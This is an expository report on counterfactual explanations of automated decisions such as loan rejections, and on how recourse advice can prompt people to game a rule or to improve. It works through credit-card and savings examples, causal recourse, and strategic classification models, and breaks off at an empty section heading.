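# Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions: how people game them and rely on them too much

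## Counterfactual explanations and recourse: what a rejected applicant is told

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states how the facts about a person would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. Banks, employers, insurers and universities use statistical models to decide whom to accept, and the people they turn down usually want to know why and what to do about it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving these people counterfactuals. In their example, a loan applicant who earns £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They meant counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better result next time.

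Advice on what to change has since become a research field called algorithmic recourse. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, put the number of algorithms for generating counterfactuals at over 350 by 2025. Given a model and a person who falls short of its threshold, most of these algorithms look for the smallest or easiest change that would get that person accepted. In this report, the decision maker is the institution that runs the model and makes the decision. The applicant is the person it decides about, who may change something and apply again.

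### A score and a threshold

These models are classifiers, which sort people into two groups, such as "approve" and "reject". A typical classifier takes a list x of the applicant's features (recorded facts such as income or the number of late payments) and computes a score h(x), often an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The decision maker sets a threshold t and accepts everyone with h(x) ≥ t. The points where h(x) = t form the decision boundary.

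The score predicts whether the applicant would repay, which the bank does not know when it decides. The bank fits the score to records of past borrowers, so a feature gets weight if it was correlated with repayment in those records, whether or not it influences repayment.

Take a bank that looks at two features. One is s, the number of months of living expenses the applicant holds in savings. The other is c, the number of credit cards the applicant has open. The bank accepts if

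s + 2c ≥ 10.

Savings help people repay, since a borrower who loses a job can live on them for a while. Cards don't help people repay, but the rule gives them weight because lenders had offered more cards to people who were already good at repaying, so people with more cards repaid more often in the bank's records.

An applicant with s = 4 and c = 1 scores 6 and gets a rejection. Suppose that each further month of savings costs this applicant 3 units of effort and each new card costs 1. Three changes bring the score to exactly 10:

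| Change | s | c | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save four more months of expenses | 8 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Save two more months and open one card | 6 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Open two more cards | 4 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

The easiest way for this applicant to get approved is to open two more credit cards. A bank that reports the easiest change will therefore write something like, "If you had held three credit cards instead of one, we would have approved your loan."

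### The nearest accepted point

In symbols, a counterfactual explanation for an applicant with features x is the solution x′ of

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≥ t.

The cost function stands for distance or effort. In the example it is three times the change in s plus the change in c. A real decision maker doesn't know how hard a month of saving is for a particular applicant, so it needs a substitute measure, and the choice matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the absolute change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies in the data, and adding up the results. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce answers that alter only one or two features, which makes them easier to communicate.

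They showed how much the result depends on the choice of distance, using a small neural network that predicts first-year law-school grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they looked for the nearest point with an average prediction. Plain squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4, which nobody can have, and an exam score of 20.6. For the same student and model, the rescaled distance left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

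Wachter and colleagues also pointed out that computer vision researchers already do this search when they look for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. They called these adversarial perturbations counterfactuals by another name. The similarity is a little uncomfortable for anyone who wants to give the output to a loan applicant as guidance, because an adversarial perturbation is meant to change the label without changing what the image shows.

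### Changes the applicant can make

For two of the five law students, the nearest accepted point involved being white instead of black. That is valuable evidence of how the network treats race, and it is useless as advice. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, dealt with this by searching over actions instead of points. Write a for a change to the features and A(x) for the set of changes open to a person with features x. Actionable recourse is then the solution of

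minimise cost(a; x) subject to h(x + a) ≥ t and a in A(x).

The set A(x) contains the changes the applicant could feasibly make. Age and race are immutable, so it allows no change to them. A doctorate is conditionally immutable, because a person can gain one but not lose it. The number of credit cards must be a whole number. If no action in A(x) reaches the threshold, the applicant has no recourse, and the method of Ustun and colleagues proves this for linear models. Ordinary features can cause this. In one of their credit models, the cause was a variable recording whether a person had ever defaulted. They noted that a lender could replace it with one recording whether the person had defaulted recently, which can change over time.

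Even when recourse exists, it may be very hard to use. Ustun and colleagues measured difficulty as the largest change, in population percentiles, that a person has to make in any one feature. They trained one credit model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35. For young adults, the median difficulty was 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second.

None of these constraints rules out the two-card advice, since anyone can open a card. Methods that apply them suggest similar changes on real credit data. For a 28-year-old applicant, the list of changes that would reverse the decision includes going from 11 open credit lines to 12 and raising the share of available credit in use from 35.89% to 36.63%.

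### Interventions and causal recourse

The discussion so far has assumed that an applicant can change each feature without affecting the others. Wachter and colleagues made this assumption openly, arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and that counterfactuals are useful without them. Advice based on it can fail badly. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of an applicant who is told that a higher income would have been enough and finds a better-paid job. The new job resets the applicant's length of employment to zero, and because the model also uses that feature, the bank rejects the applicant again.

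A causal graph is a way of writing down such dependencies. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The graph for the loan example is

savings → ability to repay → open cards.

Savings are a cause variable, meaning a feature that influences the true outcome. Open cards are an effect variable, meaning the outcome influences them but they don't influence it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of the same shape for hiring software engineers. A master's degree makes a person better qualified, and better-qualified people are more active on the code-sharing site GitHub, but a person who uses a tool to post automatic daily updates there learns nothing about programming from it.

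An intervention is an action that sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. For example, do(c = 3) means that the applicant acts to reach three cards. We work out the consequences by deleting the arrows that point into the variable, fixing its value, and tracing the change along the arrows that lead out of it. No arrows lead out of c, so do(c = 3) doesn't change the applicant's ability to repay, while do(s = 8) raises it. Past data alone cannot reveal this difference, because people with three cards and people with eight months of savings both repaid well.

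Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, rebuilt recourse on this footing. Causal recourse looks for the cheapest intervention such that the applicant's features, after all the knock-on effects, pass the threshold:

minimise cost(a; x) over feasible interventions a, subject to h(x after do(a)) ≥ t.

When the knock-on effects are uncertain, the constraint becomes a minimum probability of acceptance.

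In their loan example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the bank requires salary plus five times balance to reach $225,000. If salary and balance are treated as separate, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people put 30% of their salary into the bank. The calculation first works out what is particular to this applicant, which is the $2,500 of the balance that doesn't come from salary ($25,000 minus 30% of $75,000). It then sets the salary to a new value, say $85,000, and finally recomputes the balance as 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, which is $28,000. Since $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is $225,000, raising the salary by $10,000 is enough. Measured against the range of each feature, this change is about half as large as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

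Karimi and colleagues compared advice that ignored causal links with advice that accounted for them, for 50 rejected people in German credit data. The advice that ignored causal links required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. They drew the causal graph themselves and fitted its equations by linear regression, so these figures depend on the graph being right. A lender would have to defend its own graph and be confident that no unrecorded factor affects several of the features at once.

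Causal recourse still does not help the applicant with one card. Its constraint sets a threshold on the score, and intervening on an effect variable, here the number of cards, changes the score. Even if extra savings led to some card offers, one more month of savings would cost 3, while opening two cards costs 2. Even with a complete and correct causal graph, a bank minimising cost as Karimi and colleagues set out would again recommend the cards. The calculation can recommend saving only if the constraint includes the true outcome, as it does in improvement-focused recourse.

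### Reason codes and feature attributions

Most rejected applicants today do not receive a counterfactual. In the United States, where lenders have long had a legal duty to give reasons, they get reason codes, a short list of the factors that counted most against them. Barocas and colleagues quote typical wordings such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "length of employment". The federal consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, considers more than four reasons unlikely to help, and does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

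Official guidance suggests that a lender choose its reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of either people who only just passed or all applicants. Barocas and colleagues observe that neither method uses the decision boundary, and that it is unclear whether firms use either one. They see reason codes as justifying a decision by naming what the lender held against the applicant, even if the applicant can do nothing about it, while a counterfactual gives practical guidance on the easiest way to get approved.

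Feature attributions are the numerical version of reason codes. An attribution method gives each feature a number for its contribution to the score, and lenders often turn the largest ones into reason codes. The two dominant methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses cooperative game theory to divide the score among the features according to what each adds on average. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the real one for inputs similar to the applicant's, and uses the simple model's coefficients as the attributions.

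In the loan example, these methods and the counterfactual can identify different factors, even though all three accurately describe the same rule. Suppose that people who only just pass have, on average, eight months of savings and one card. The applicant has four months less in savings and the same number of cards. A reason code will therefore name savings, and SHAP, using this group for comparison, will attribute the whole four-point shortfall to savings. The counterfactual that requires the least change mentions only cards.

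Reason codes are often poor guides to getting accepted. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) took the four features with the highest attribution scores for each rejected person in three consumer-credit datasets. They checked whether changing any one of those features, by any feasible amount, would reverse the decision. For a logistic regression model on a home-equity credit dataset, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations contained no feature that would do this.

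At most 41.0% of explanations could have passed this strict test, because under that model 22.2% of rejected people could not get accepted whatever they did, and another 36.8% had to change two or more features together. SHAP identified a useful feature for a little over half of the people who had one, and LIME did so for fewer than one in five.

Leaving out the direction of change can also do harm. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 who, if only income changed, would be approved by a more complex model only if it fell by at least 581. An applicant like this who reads "income" on a rejection letter will try to earn more. A counterfactual would give the direction and the amount, though a bank is unlikely to want to put that in a letter.

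### The advice to open two cards

The two-card letter is true, specific and cheap to act on. It can go wrong in two ways.

One problem is that the applicant may use the explanation to game the rule. The applicant opens two cards, scores 10 and gets the loan, but is no more able to repay it than when the bank rejected them. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same case, dummy credit card accounts, as their standard example of gaming. The bank loses money if the applicant defaults, and Ustun and colleagues warn that advice that gets applicants a loan without improving their ability to repay it can harm them too.

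The bank could instead advise the applicant to save for four months. If the loan is worth 15 units of effort to the applicant, saving is still worthwhile, since it takes 12 units. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) argue in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* that, among the changes an applicant would be willing to make, the decision maker should name the one that makes repayment most likely. However, they assume that people who change their features repay at the same rate as people who already had those features. This assumption is false for anyone who opened the cards because of the letter.

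The other failure happens when an applicant takes the explanation as advice. If a bank's letter mentions credit cards, the applicant may assume the bank thinks more cards would be good for them. But the calculation behind the letter uses only an assumed difficulty for each change and a threshold on a score. It does not account for how the change would affect the applicant's finances or the rest of their life. In the following two examples, the explanation is correct about the model, but the applicant would be unwise to follow it. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance and hears from a lender that staying longer in the present job would help. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a parent who learns that $10,000 more in income would secure a loan, but who cannot take on more shifts because of childcare. Paying for some purchases with a debit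 card might have worked as well.

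## Gaming and improvement: when does following the advice count as cheating?

The applicant could get the loan either by saving for four more months or by opening two credit cards. Saving is an improvement because it raises both the bank's prediction and the true outcome the bank is trying to predict. Opening the cards is gaming because it raises only the prediction.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned this distinction into a formula. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise, and suppose an applicant with features x responds to the rule f by changing them to x′. The improvement that the rule brings about in this applicant is

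I(f; x) = P(Y = 1 after do(X = x′), given x) − P(Y = 1 given x).

The first term is the chance that this same applicant would repay after making the change, and the second is the chance without it. Say the applicant has a 70% chance of repaying with four months of savings, and each further month adds 5 percentage points. Increasing savings to eight months then gives I = 0.20. Opening two cards doesn't change the chance of repaying, so it gives I = 0.

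Miller and colleagues average I over all applicants and say that a rule incentivises improvement if the average is positive and gaming otherwise. A rule can therefore count as incentivising improvement even when many applicants game it.

### Fraud and adversarial examples

Fraud means reporting false features. An applicant who has four months of savings and claims eight has committed fraud, even though savings are a cause of repayment, because the claim adds nothing to the account. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, make the same distinction between studying for an exam and cheating on it.

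The applicant really does have three cards, and if the bank's own letter suggested opening them, it is hard to say whom the applicant has cheated. Miller and colleagues note that people tend to use "gaming" as a term of disapproval, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. In the formula, it means only that the chance of repayment stayed the same.

Adversarial images exploit a mistake in the model, which anyone can see by comparing the image with the classifier's answer, but gaming can work without such a mistake. The two cards would still work even if the bank's rule were the best possible predictor for its past borrowers, because the applicant has broken the link between holding cards and repaying that the rule relied on. Fitting the rule more closely to the old records would not restore that link.

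### Hard cases

Even opening cards and leaving them unused is less clearly gaming than it looks. If a borrower who loses a job can live on credit for two months and then catch up, more cards may prevent some defaults, and opening them is partly an improvement. The loan example assumes that this doesn't happen, but a real bank would have to check.

Credit card balances are harder to classify. Card issuers typically report each customer's balance to credit bureaus once a month. Someone who pays off £2,000 the day before the report and borrows it again a week later is gaming the system. The reported figure was true that day, but it makes them look less indebted than they are for most of the month. Someone who pays off £2,000 for good produces the same record, but this is an improvement because they now have less debt to service. So a bank has to ask which action produced the change, because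 sorting features into honest and gameable ones isn't enough.

The same goes for activity on GitHub. An applicant learns nothing from the automated updates that König and colleagues describe, but might learn from writing real open-source software. Miller and colleagues point out that two causal graphs would explain why good engineers contribute more. Skill may lead people to contribute, or contributing may make them skilled. An applicant who contributes more becomes a better engineer only if the second graph is correct.

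Whether a kind of exam preparation counts as improvement or gaming depends on what the examiner wants to measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Koretz says that supporters of high-stakes testing want the first three. Cheating is plainly unwanted. Reallocation, which means moving time towards the topics on the test, is an improvement if the true outcome is knowledge of those topics, but may be neutral or harmful if it is knowledge of the whole subject.

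Some responses make the true outcome worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child welfare risk score that counts a family's past use of public services such as food stamps. A family that avoids food stamps to look less risky may improve its score while its child goes hungrier.

### A signal that improves nothing

Suppose a certificate teaches its holders nothing about managing money, but getting it takes reliable borrowers 10 units of effort and unreliable borrowers 20. If the loan is worth 15 units of effort to everyone, only reliable borrowers will get the certificate, and a bank that lends only to certificate holders will make no mistakes.

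Everyone who gets the certificate is gaming by the definition above, because it doesn't improve their ability to repay. Yet the certificate improves the bank's predictions, and the reliable borrowers pay 10 units each to provide that information. In the job-market signalling model that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, a costly action can likewise reveal who is talented without making anyone more productive.

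The signal works only because applicants who have the quality the bank cares about can send it more easily. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) contrast a causal feature with a correlational one in a model of hiring. Talented applicants can improve the causal feature more easily than others can. Everyone can change the correlational feature equally easily, with almost no effort, so once applicants know about it, the employer can no longer use it to tell talented applicants from the rest. The two credit cards are a correlational feature.

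How hard it is to game a decision can also depend on traits the decision-maker isn't trying to measure. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people who differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can exaggerate it. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their skill at gaming and less about what they would naturally do. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) examines cases where gaming is harder for some social groups than for others. For example, if people with rich parents can more easily afford a certificate, the bank will learn from it who has rich parents.

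A signal can also lose its value when technology makes it easy to produce. A well-written job application used to be some evidence of the applicant's ability. Employers on Freelancer.com valued this evidence because they could receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* With a language model, anyone can produce a polished, customised application. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that these models improved cover letters, especially for weaker applicants, but made the letters less informative overall. Recruiters who learned about the use of language models placed more value on high-quality letters written by people.

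### Dividing effort among activities

If a bank would rather see saving than card-opening, it can try to write a rule that makes saving the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when this is possible. In their model, an applicant has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several activities. The decision maker can't see the activities, only the features they produce. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the effort spent on each activity. The value of feature i is

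Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …),

where αⱼᵢ says how much a unit of effort on activity j contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function with diminishing returns. The decision maker chooses a rule that turns features into a score, and the applicant divides the effort so as to get the highest score.

In their example, a class has a test and homework. A student can study, which helps with both, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose a unit of effort spent studying adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, a unit spent cheating adds 3 to the test, and a unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating or copying is then the more efficient way to raise either score alone. But matching the gains from one unit of studying takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 4/3 units in total, so studying takes less effort for a student who wants to do well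 on both.

The teacher still has to choose the weights well. If marks rise in proportion to effort and each piece counts for half the grade, a unit of studying adds 2 to the grade and a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. If the test counts for 80%, cheating adds 2.4 and studying still adds 2. Studying is the best choice when the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade.

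Suppose instead that cheating and copying each add 5 per unit rather than 3. Two fifths of a unit of cheating and two fifths of copying then raise the marks as much as a whole unit of studying. The student can use the remaining fifth to raise both marks further, so no choice of weights can make this student study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan define the substitutability κ of an activity as the least total effort, spread over any activities, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of that activity does. Since an activity can always replace itself, κ is at most 1. If κ = 1, some rule leads applicants to put all their effort into the activity. If κ is less than 1, no rule that rewards higher feature values will get them to put any effort into it. They also prove that if any rule of this type produces the desired division of effort, a weighted sum of the features does too, and an algorithm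 can find the weights efficiently.

In the loan example, opening cards doesn't improve the savings feature, so κ = 1 for saving and the bank can encourage it. A month of savings takes three times as much effort as opening a card, so it must count for at least three times as much in the score. Under the current rule, it counts for half as much as a card. Changing the weights would make the bank's predictions somewhat less accurate for applicants who haven't responded to the rule, because the number of cards helped predict repayment.

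The result changes if the applicant can borrow money from a relative for a week and put it in the account. Suppose raising recorded savings by a month's expenses takes 1 unit of effort this way and 3 units by really saving. Then κ for saving falls to 1/3, and the bank cannot get the applicant to save by changing the weights on savings and cards. It would need another feature, such as the average balance over a year.

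Testing people repeatedly can also make improvement more worthwhile than gaming. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, study a case where gaming and improvement raise the same feature but gaming takes less effort, so everybody games in a single test. They then consider a series of tests with rising rewards. Skill mostly carries over from one test to the next, but gaming takes new effort each time. If the thresholds rise in suitably small steps, a person who never games does better in the long run than one who never improves.

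Kleinberg and Raghavan's applicants always use all the effort they have to raise their score as high as possible, whereas a loan applicant can stop at the threshold. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops this assumption and also allows for applicants who don't fully understand the rule or the effects of their own actions. A more serious limitation is that the decision maker has to know every αⱼᵢ and which activities are worth encouraging. A teacher may well know that studying is better than copying, but a bank that uses 200 features probably doesn't know what many of them do.

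### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues argue that the bank cannot get around this problem with a clever algorithm. Their argument has four premises.

1. Applicants can change the true outcome only by intervening on its causes.
2. Applicants act roughly in their own interest, choosing a change whose benefit minus cost is close to the best available.
3. Wherever one variable directly influences another, some intervention on the first would raise the average value of the second.
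4. Somebody has a procedure that takes any distribution of data and any cost function, and either returns a rule that incentivises improvement or correctly reports that there is none.

Suppose we know that cards and repayment are directly linked but not which influences the other. We run the procedure with repayment as the outcome, and specify that applicants can change their number of cards effortlessly but that changing anything else is prohibitively difficult. If cards influence repayment, then by assumption some change in cards would raise it. A rule could reward that change, so the procedure has to return a rule. If repayment influences cards, changing cards doesn't affect repayment, so the procedure has to report failure. The result therefore shows which influences the other, and repeating this for every link gives the direction of every arrow in the graph.

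Data on past borrowers cannot, in general, settle those directions. Anyone who designs good incentives must therefore have causal knowledge from another source, perhaps an experiment or an expert. Kleinberg and Raghavan's table of αⱼᵢ, for example, contains such knowledge.

The third premise can fail, for example when a variable increases the outcome's spread without changing its average. Miller and colleagues prove that the premise holds, given a standard technical condition, in a large family of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The fourth premise limits the result more. It concerns a procedure that works for every outcome and every cost function, but a bank needs something far less general. A bank that knows savings help people repay and are hard to fake can reward saving without knowing the rest of the graph. Miller and colleagues write that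 their theorems "are not hardness results per se".

A good rule can still use effect variables. Miller and colleagues give an example with a cause X, an outcome Y and an effect Z, where the rule uses only Z. If raising X and Z together is easier than raising Z alone, people responding to the rule will raise both, and Y will rise with X. Rewarding people for having extra credit cards could encourage saving in this way if card issuers waived their fees for customers who built up savings first.

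### Learning the causes from applicants

Causal graphs are rarely available in practice, but Bechavod and colleagues argue that a decision maker can learn the causes by watching how applicants respond.

In their example, a university finds two predictors of success in its records, school grades and the make of car an applicant's parents drive to the visit day. If the university puts weight on grades, applicants study harder and later do better. If it puts weight on cars, families rent expensive ones and the students do no better than before. The correlation between cars and success then weakens, so cars will count for less when the university next fits its formula.

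In the formal model, the decision maker publishes linear weights, and each applicant puts a limited amount of effort into the one feature that raises their score most per unit of effort. The decision maker then observes the true outcomes and periodically refits the weights by least squares. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, with enough applicants and a suitable rule for choosing between equally good fits, the weights approach the true effects of the features.

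The proof needs some generous assumptions. It assumes that changing one feature affects no other, that the unexplained part of the outcome averages zero whatever the applicant's features, and that every change is real, since fraud would make a true cause look useless. It also assumes that the decision maker sees everyone's outcome. But a bank sees repayment only for people it has lent to, so to learn that opening a card doesn't improve repayment, it must lend to people who opened one and wait for some of them to default.

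*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) does not sort features into causes and effects in advance. Shrivastava and colleagues assume, as Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez do, that people who change their features do as well as people who already had those features. Together with their other assumptions, this means that responding to the rule can never make anyone less qualified. The approach makes sense when the features are skills or substantive credentials, but not when they are unused credit cards.

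Records of people who apply twice may be more useful. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) developed methods for estimating the effects of recourse from data on the same people before and after they act. The methods allow for a person's unrecorded circumstances to have partly changed in the meantime. A lender that gives advice and takes second applications could collect such data, though it would have none when it wrote its first advice letters.

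### Recommending the cheapest improvement

If the bank does know enough about causes, it can leave the rule alone and change the advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, replaced the requirement that the model accept the applicant with a requirement on the true outcome:

minimise cost(a; x) over feasible interventions a, subject to P(Y = 1 after do(a), given x) ≥ γ.

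γ is the chance of a good outcome that the advice must reach. Suppose the bank sets γ = 0.9. Opening two cards takes 2 units of effort but leaves the applicant's chance of repaying at 70%. Saving for two months and opening one card takes 7 units and raises the chance to 80%. Saving for four months takes 12 units and raises it to 90%, so the bank recommends that. Acting on an effect variable takes effort without raising the chance of repayment, so this method never recommends it.

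The method has two versions. The individual version uses everything known about the applicant, but it needs the full equations behind the causal graph. The group version estimates an action's effect on a group of similar people, and it needs only the graph and the assumption that no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables at once. For instance, a hospital advising a visitor to get vaccinated against Covid might report the effect for people with the same postcode.

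An applicant who improves also wants to be accepted. Suppose the model's score after the action equals, on average, the true chance of success, γ. Accepted applicants score at most 1 and rejected ones at most the threshold t. If the share accepted is η, the average score can therefore be no higher than η + (1 − η)t, which gives

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

At least 90% of those who follow the advice will be accepted if γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5. König and colleagues show that an ordinary well-fitted model meets the condition for the group version if the new feature values lie within the range of the training data. The individual version needs a special predictor that also uses the applicant's features from before the change.

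The method was compared with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse on four artificial or partly artificial datasets with known causal equations. In the three that allowed gaming, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse improved almost nobody. In a simulation of hiring programmers, both recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, while the new method recommended a degree or work experience.

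In the fourth dataset, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so causal recourse couldn't recommend gaming. But only about half of the people who followed it had a good outcome, because it aimed no higher than the 50% threshold. Improvement-focused advice required more effort from applicants than causal recourse did. König and colleagues gave all the methods correct causal knowledge, so the experiments don't show how well the advice would work if the causal graph were wrong.

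### Is it paternalistic to recommend the harder route?

Following the improved letter takes the applicant 12 units of effort, when 2 would get the loan. This is only partly paternalistic, because the bank wants to protect its own money as well as keep the applicant out of a loan they can't repay. König and colleagues point out that a decision maker who promises to honour advice that improves nothing has committed itself to making wrong decisions. A bank has no obvious duty to make such a promise.

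The advice is harder to defend for applicants who would have repaid anyway. A recent immigrant might have a secure job that the model doesn't take into account, and only one card because local lenders never offered another. Opening two cards wouldn't change this person's chance of repaying, so it counts as gaming, but it would also correct a mistaken rejection. The improvement-focused letter tells them to spend months building up savings they don't need. The bank can't identify such people because on paper they look like everyone else with four months of savings and one card.

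The method also doesn't check whether the recommended action is worth taking. The letter could advise an applicant to spend 12 units to get a loan they value at 10.

Some applicants want to dispute a decision more than they want to improve. König and colleagues describe a person turned away from an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated would hide the reason for the refusal. They suggest also giving such people explanations that reveal the reason, and they accept that gaming may be justified when a model's behavior is morally questionable. A bank could likewise recommend saving and add that the number of cards counted against the applicant. Careful readers would then also learn that changing how many cards they have is an easier way to get approved.

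## Strategic classification: what happens when applicants respond to the rule

Suppose the bank publishes its rule, s + 2c ≥ 10, and a loan is worth 15 units of effort to everyone. A person with no savings and no cards can open five cards for 5 units of effort and score exactly 10. Everyone can now get a loan, so the rule no longer helps the bank tell who will repay.

The bank could raise the threshold. Since 15 units of effort are enough to open 15 cards, which add 30 points, a threshold of 40 would deter everyone who started with fewer than 10 points. It would also lead a borrower who started with 12 points to open 14 more cards.

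Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features in response to the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model. It opens with the example of a school that favours applicants with many books at home, because the number of books predicts how well a child will do. Parents who learn of this can buy books that nobody will read.

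### A game in which the decision maker moves first

The model is a game with three steps.

1. The decision maker publishes a rule f.
2. Each applicant, knowing f, changes their features in whatever way gives them the highest benefit minus cost.
3. The decision maker applies f to the changed features.

Let f(y) be 1 if the rule accepts features y and 0 if not, let c(x, y) be the cost of changing x into y, and measure costs so that acceptance is worth 1. The best response of an applicant with features x is then

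Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

The decision maker chooses f to maximise

P(f(Δ(x)) = h(x)),

where h(x) is the correct decision for the applicant's original features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one player commits to a move and the other then responds. Going first is an advantage here. The decision maker can work out how applicants would respond to each possible rule and commit to the one that will be most accurate after they have responded.

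In the best response, applicants whom the rule already accepts stay where they are. The others find the accepted point with the lowest cost to reach, and move there if that cost is less than acceptance is worth to them. A counterfactual explanation gives this same point. If the bank measures cost as the applicant does, an applicant who has the explanation can best-respond without knowing anything else about the rule.

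Hardt and colleagues wanted rules that would work under public scrutiny. They argue that secrecy is unreliable because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. In their model, applicants therefore know the rule f exactly. If the bank reveals only part of its rule, applicants have to guess the rest, and the model's guarantees no longer apply.

The model also treats every change as gaming, since h depends on the original features. If an applicant saves for four months and becomes able to repay, lending to them still counts as a mistake. This assumption makes sense for unread books and unused credit cards, but not for savings.

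### Separable costs

Hardt and colleagues prove their main result for separable costs. In the simplest case, each set of features has a price g(x), and an applicant who changes x into y pays only the difference:

c(x, y) = max{0, g(y) − g(x)}.

A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. In the loan example, the effort it takes to build up s months of savings and c cards from nothing is g = 3s + c.

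With these costs, an applicant who wants a loan changes to the cheapest features that the rule accepts. Under the published rule, these are five cards and no savings, where g = 5. Applicants get the loan unless their own g is 15 or more below 5, so everybody gets one. Any other rule whose cheapest accepted features have g = 5 would give loans to the same people. The bank can therefore do just as well with a threshold on g, and only has to choose the threshold.

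If the bank requires 3s + c ≥ 39, for instance, it will lend to people whose score started above 24, such as someone with eight months of savings and one card, who starts at 25. A month of savings now counts three times as much as a card, in proportion to what each costs.

To choose the threshold, the decision maker takes a sample of past cases, tries each threshold that would change a decision, and keeps the one with the fewest errors after applicants respond. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough cases, this method has a high probability of coming within any chosen margin of the best accuracy any rule could achieve against applicants who best-respond. The number of cases required does not depend on how complicated the correct decisions are. Complicated patterns ordinarily take more data to learn, but here the applicants' responses obscure the details, leaving only the threshold to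 learn.

The best achievable accuracy can still be poor. Someone with no savings and 25 cards also has g = 25, so no rule can separate this person from the one with eight months of savings. The result holds only if the decision maker knows the cost function and all applicants share it.

Separable costs are a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that they imply that, for any two sets of features, going from one to the other must be free in at least one direction. In the loan example, an applicant could swap a month of savings for three cards for free, as if spending the savings gave back the effort of building them up. Real applicants can't do this, just as a student can't trade in a record of after-school activities for a higher exam score.

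For general cost functions, finding the best rule can be extremely hard. Hardt and colleagues construct populations in which each person finds it worthwhile to imitate only certain others. If the decision maker accepts a set of features, it admits everyone who finds it worthwhile to acquire them, qualified or not. To admit the right people, it has to choose which sets to accept from an enormous number of combinations. They prove that a method for solving this problem would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get very close to the best rule in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) takes this as a reason to study weaker goals, such as finding a rule that no small change would improve.

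Many real cases lie in between. If applicants can choose among several methods of changing their features, each with a separable cost function, a version of the algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of methods.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They gave each of 15 features a rough cost to the spammer of changing it. Deleting a web address defeats the purpose of most spam, so they made it ten times as costly as adding words. They then computed how spammers would respond, letting the true costs differ from the ones their algorithm assumed. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the spammers could make only small changes. No actual spammers took part, so the experiment tested the algorithm but not whether people respond as the model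 assumes.

### The cost to qualified applicants

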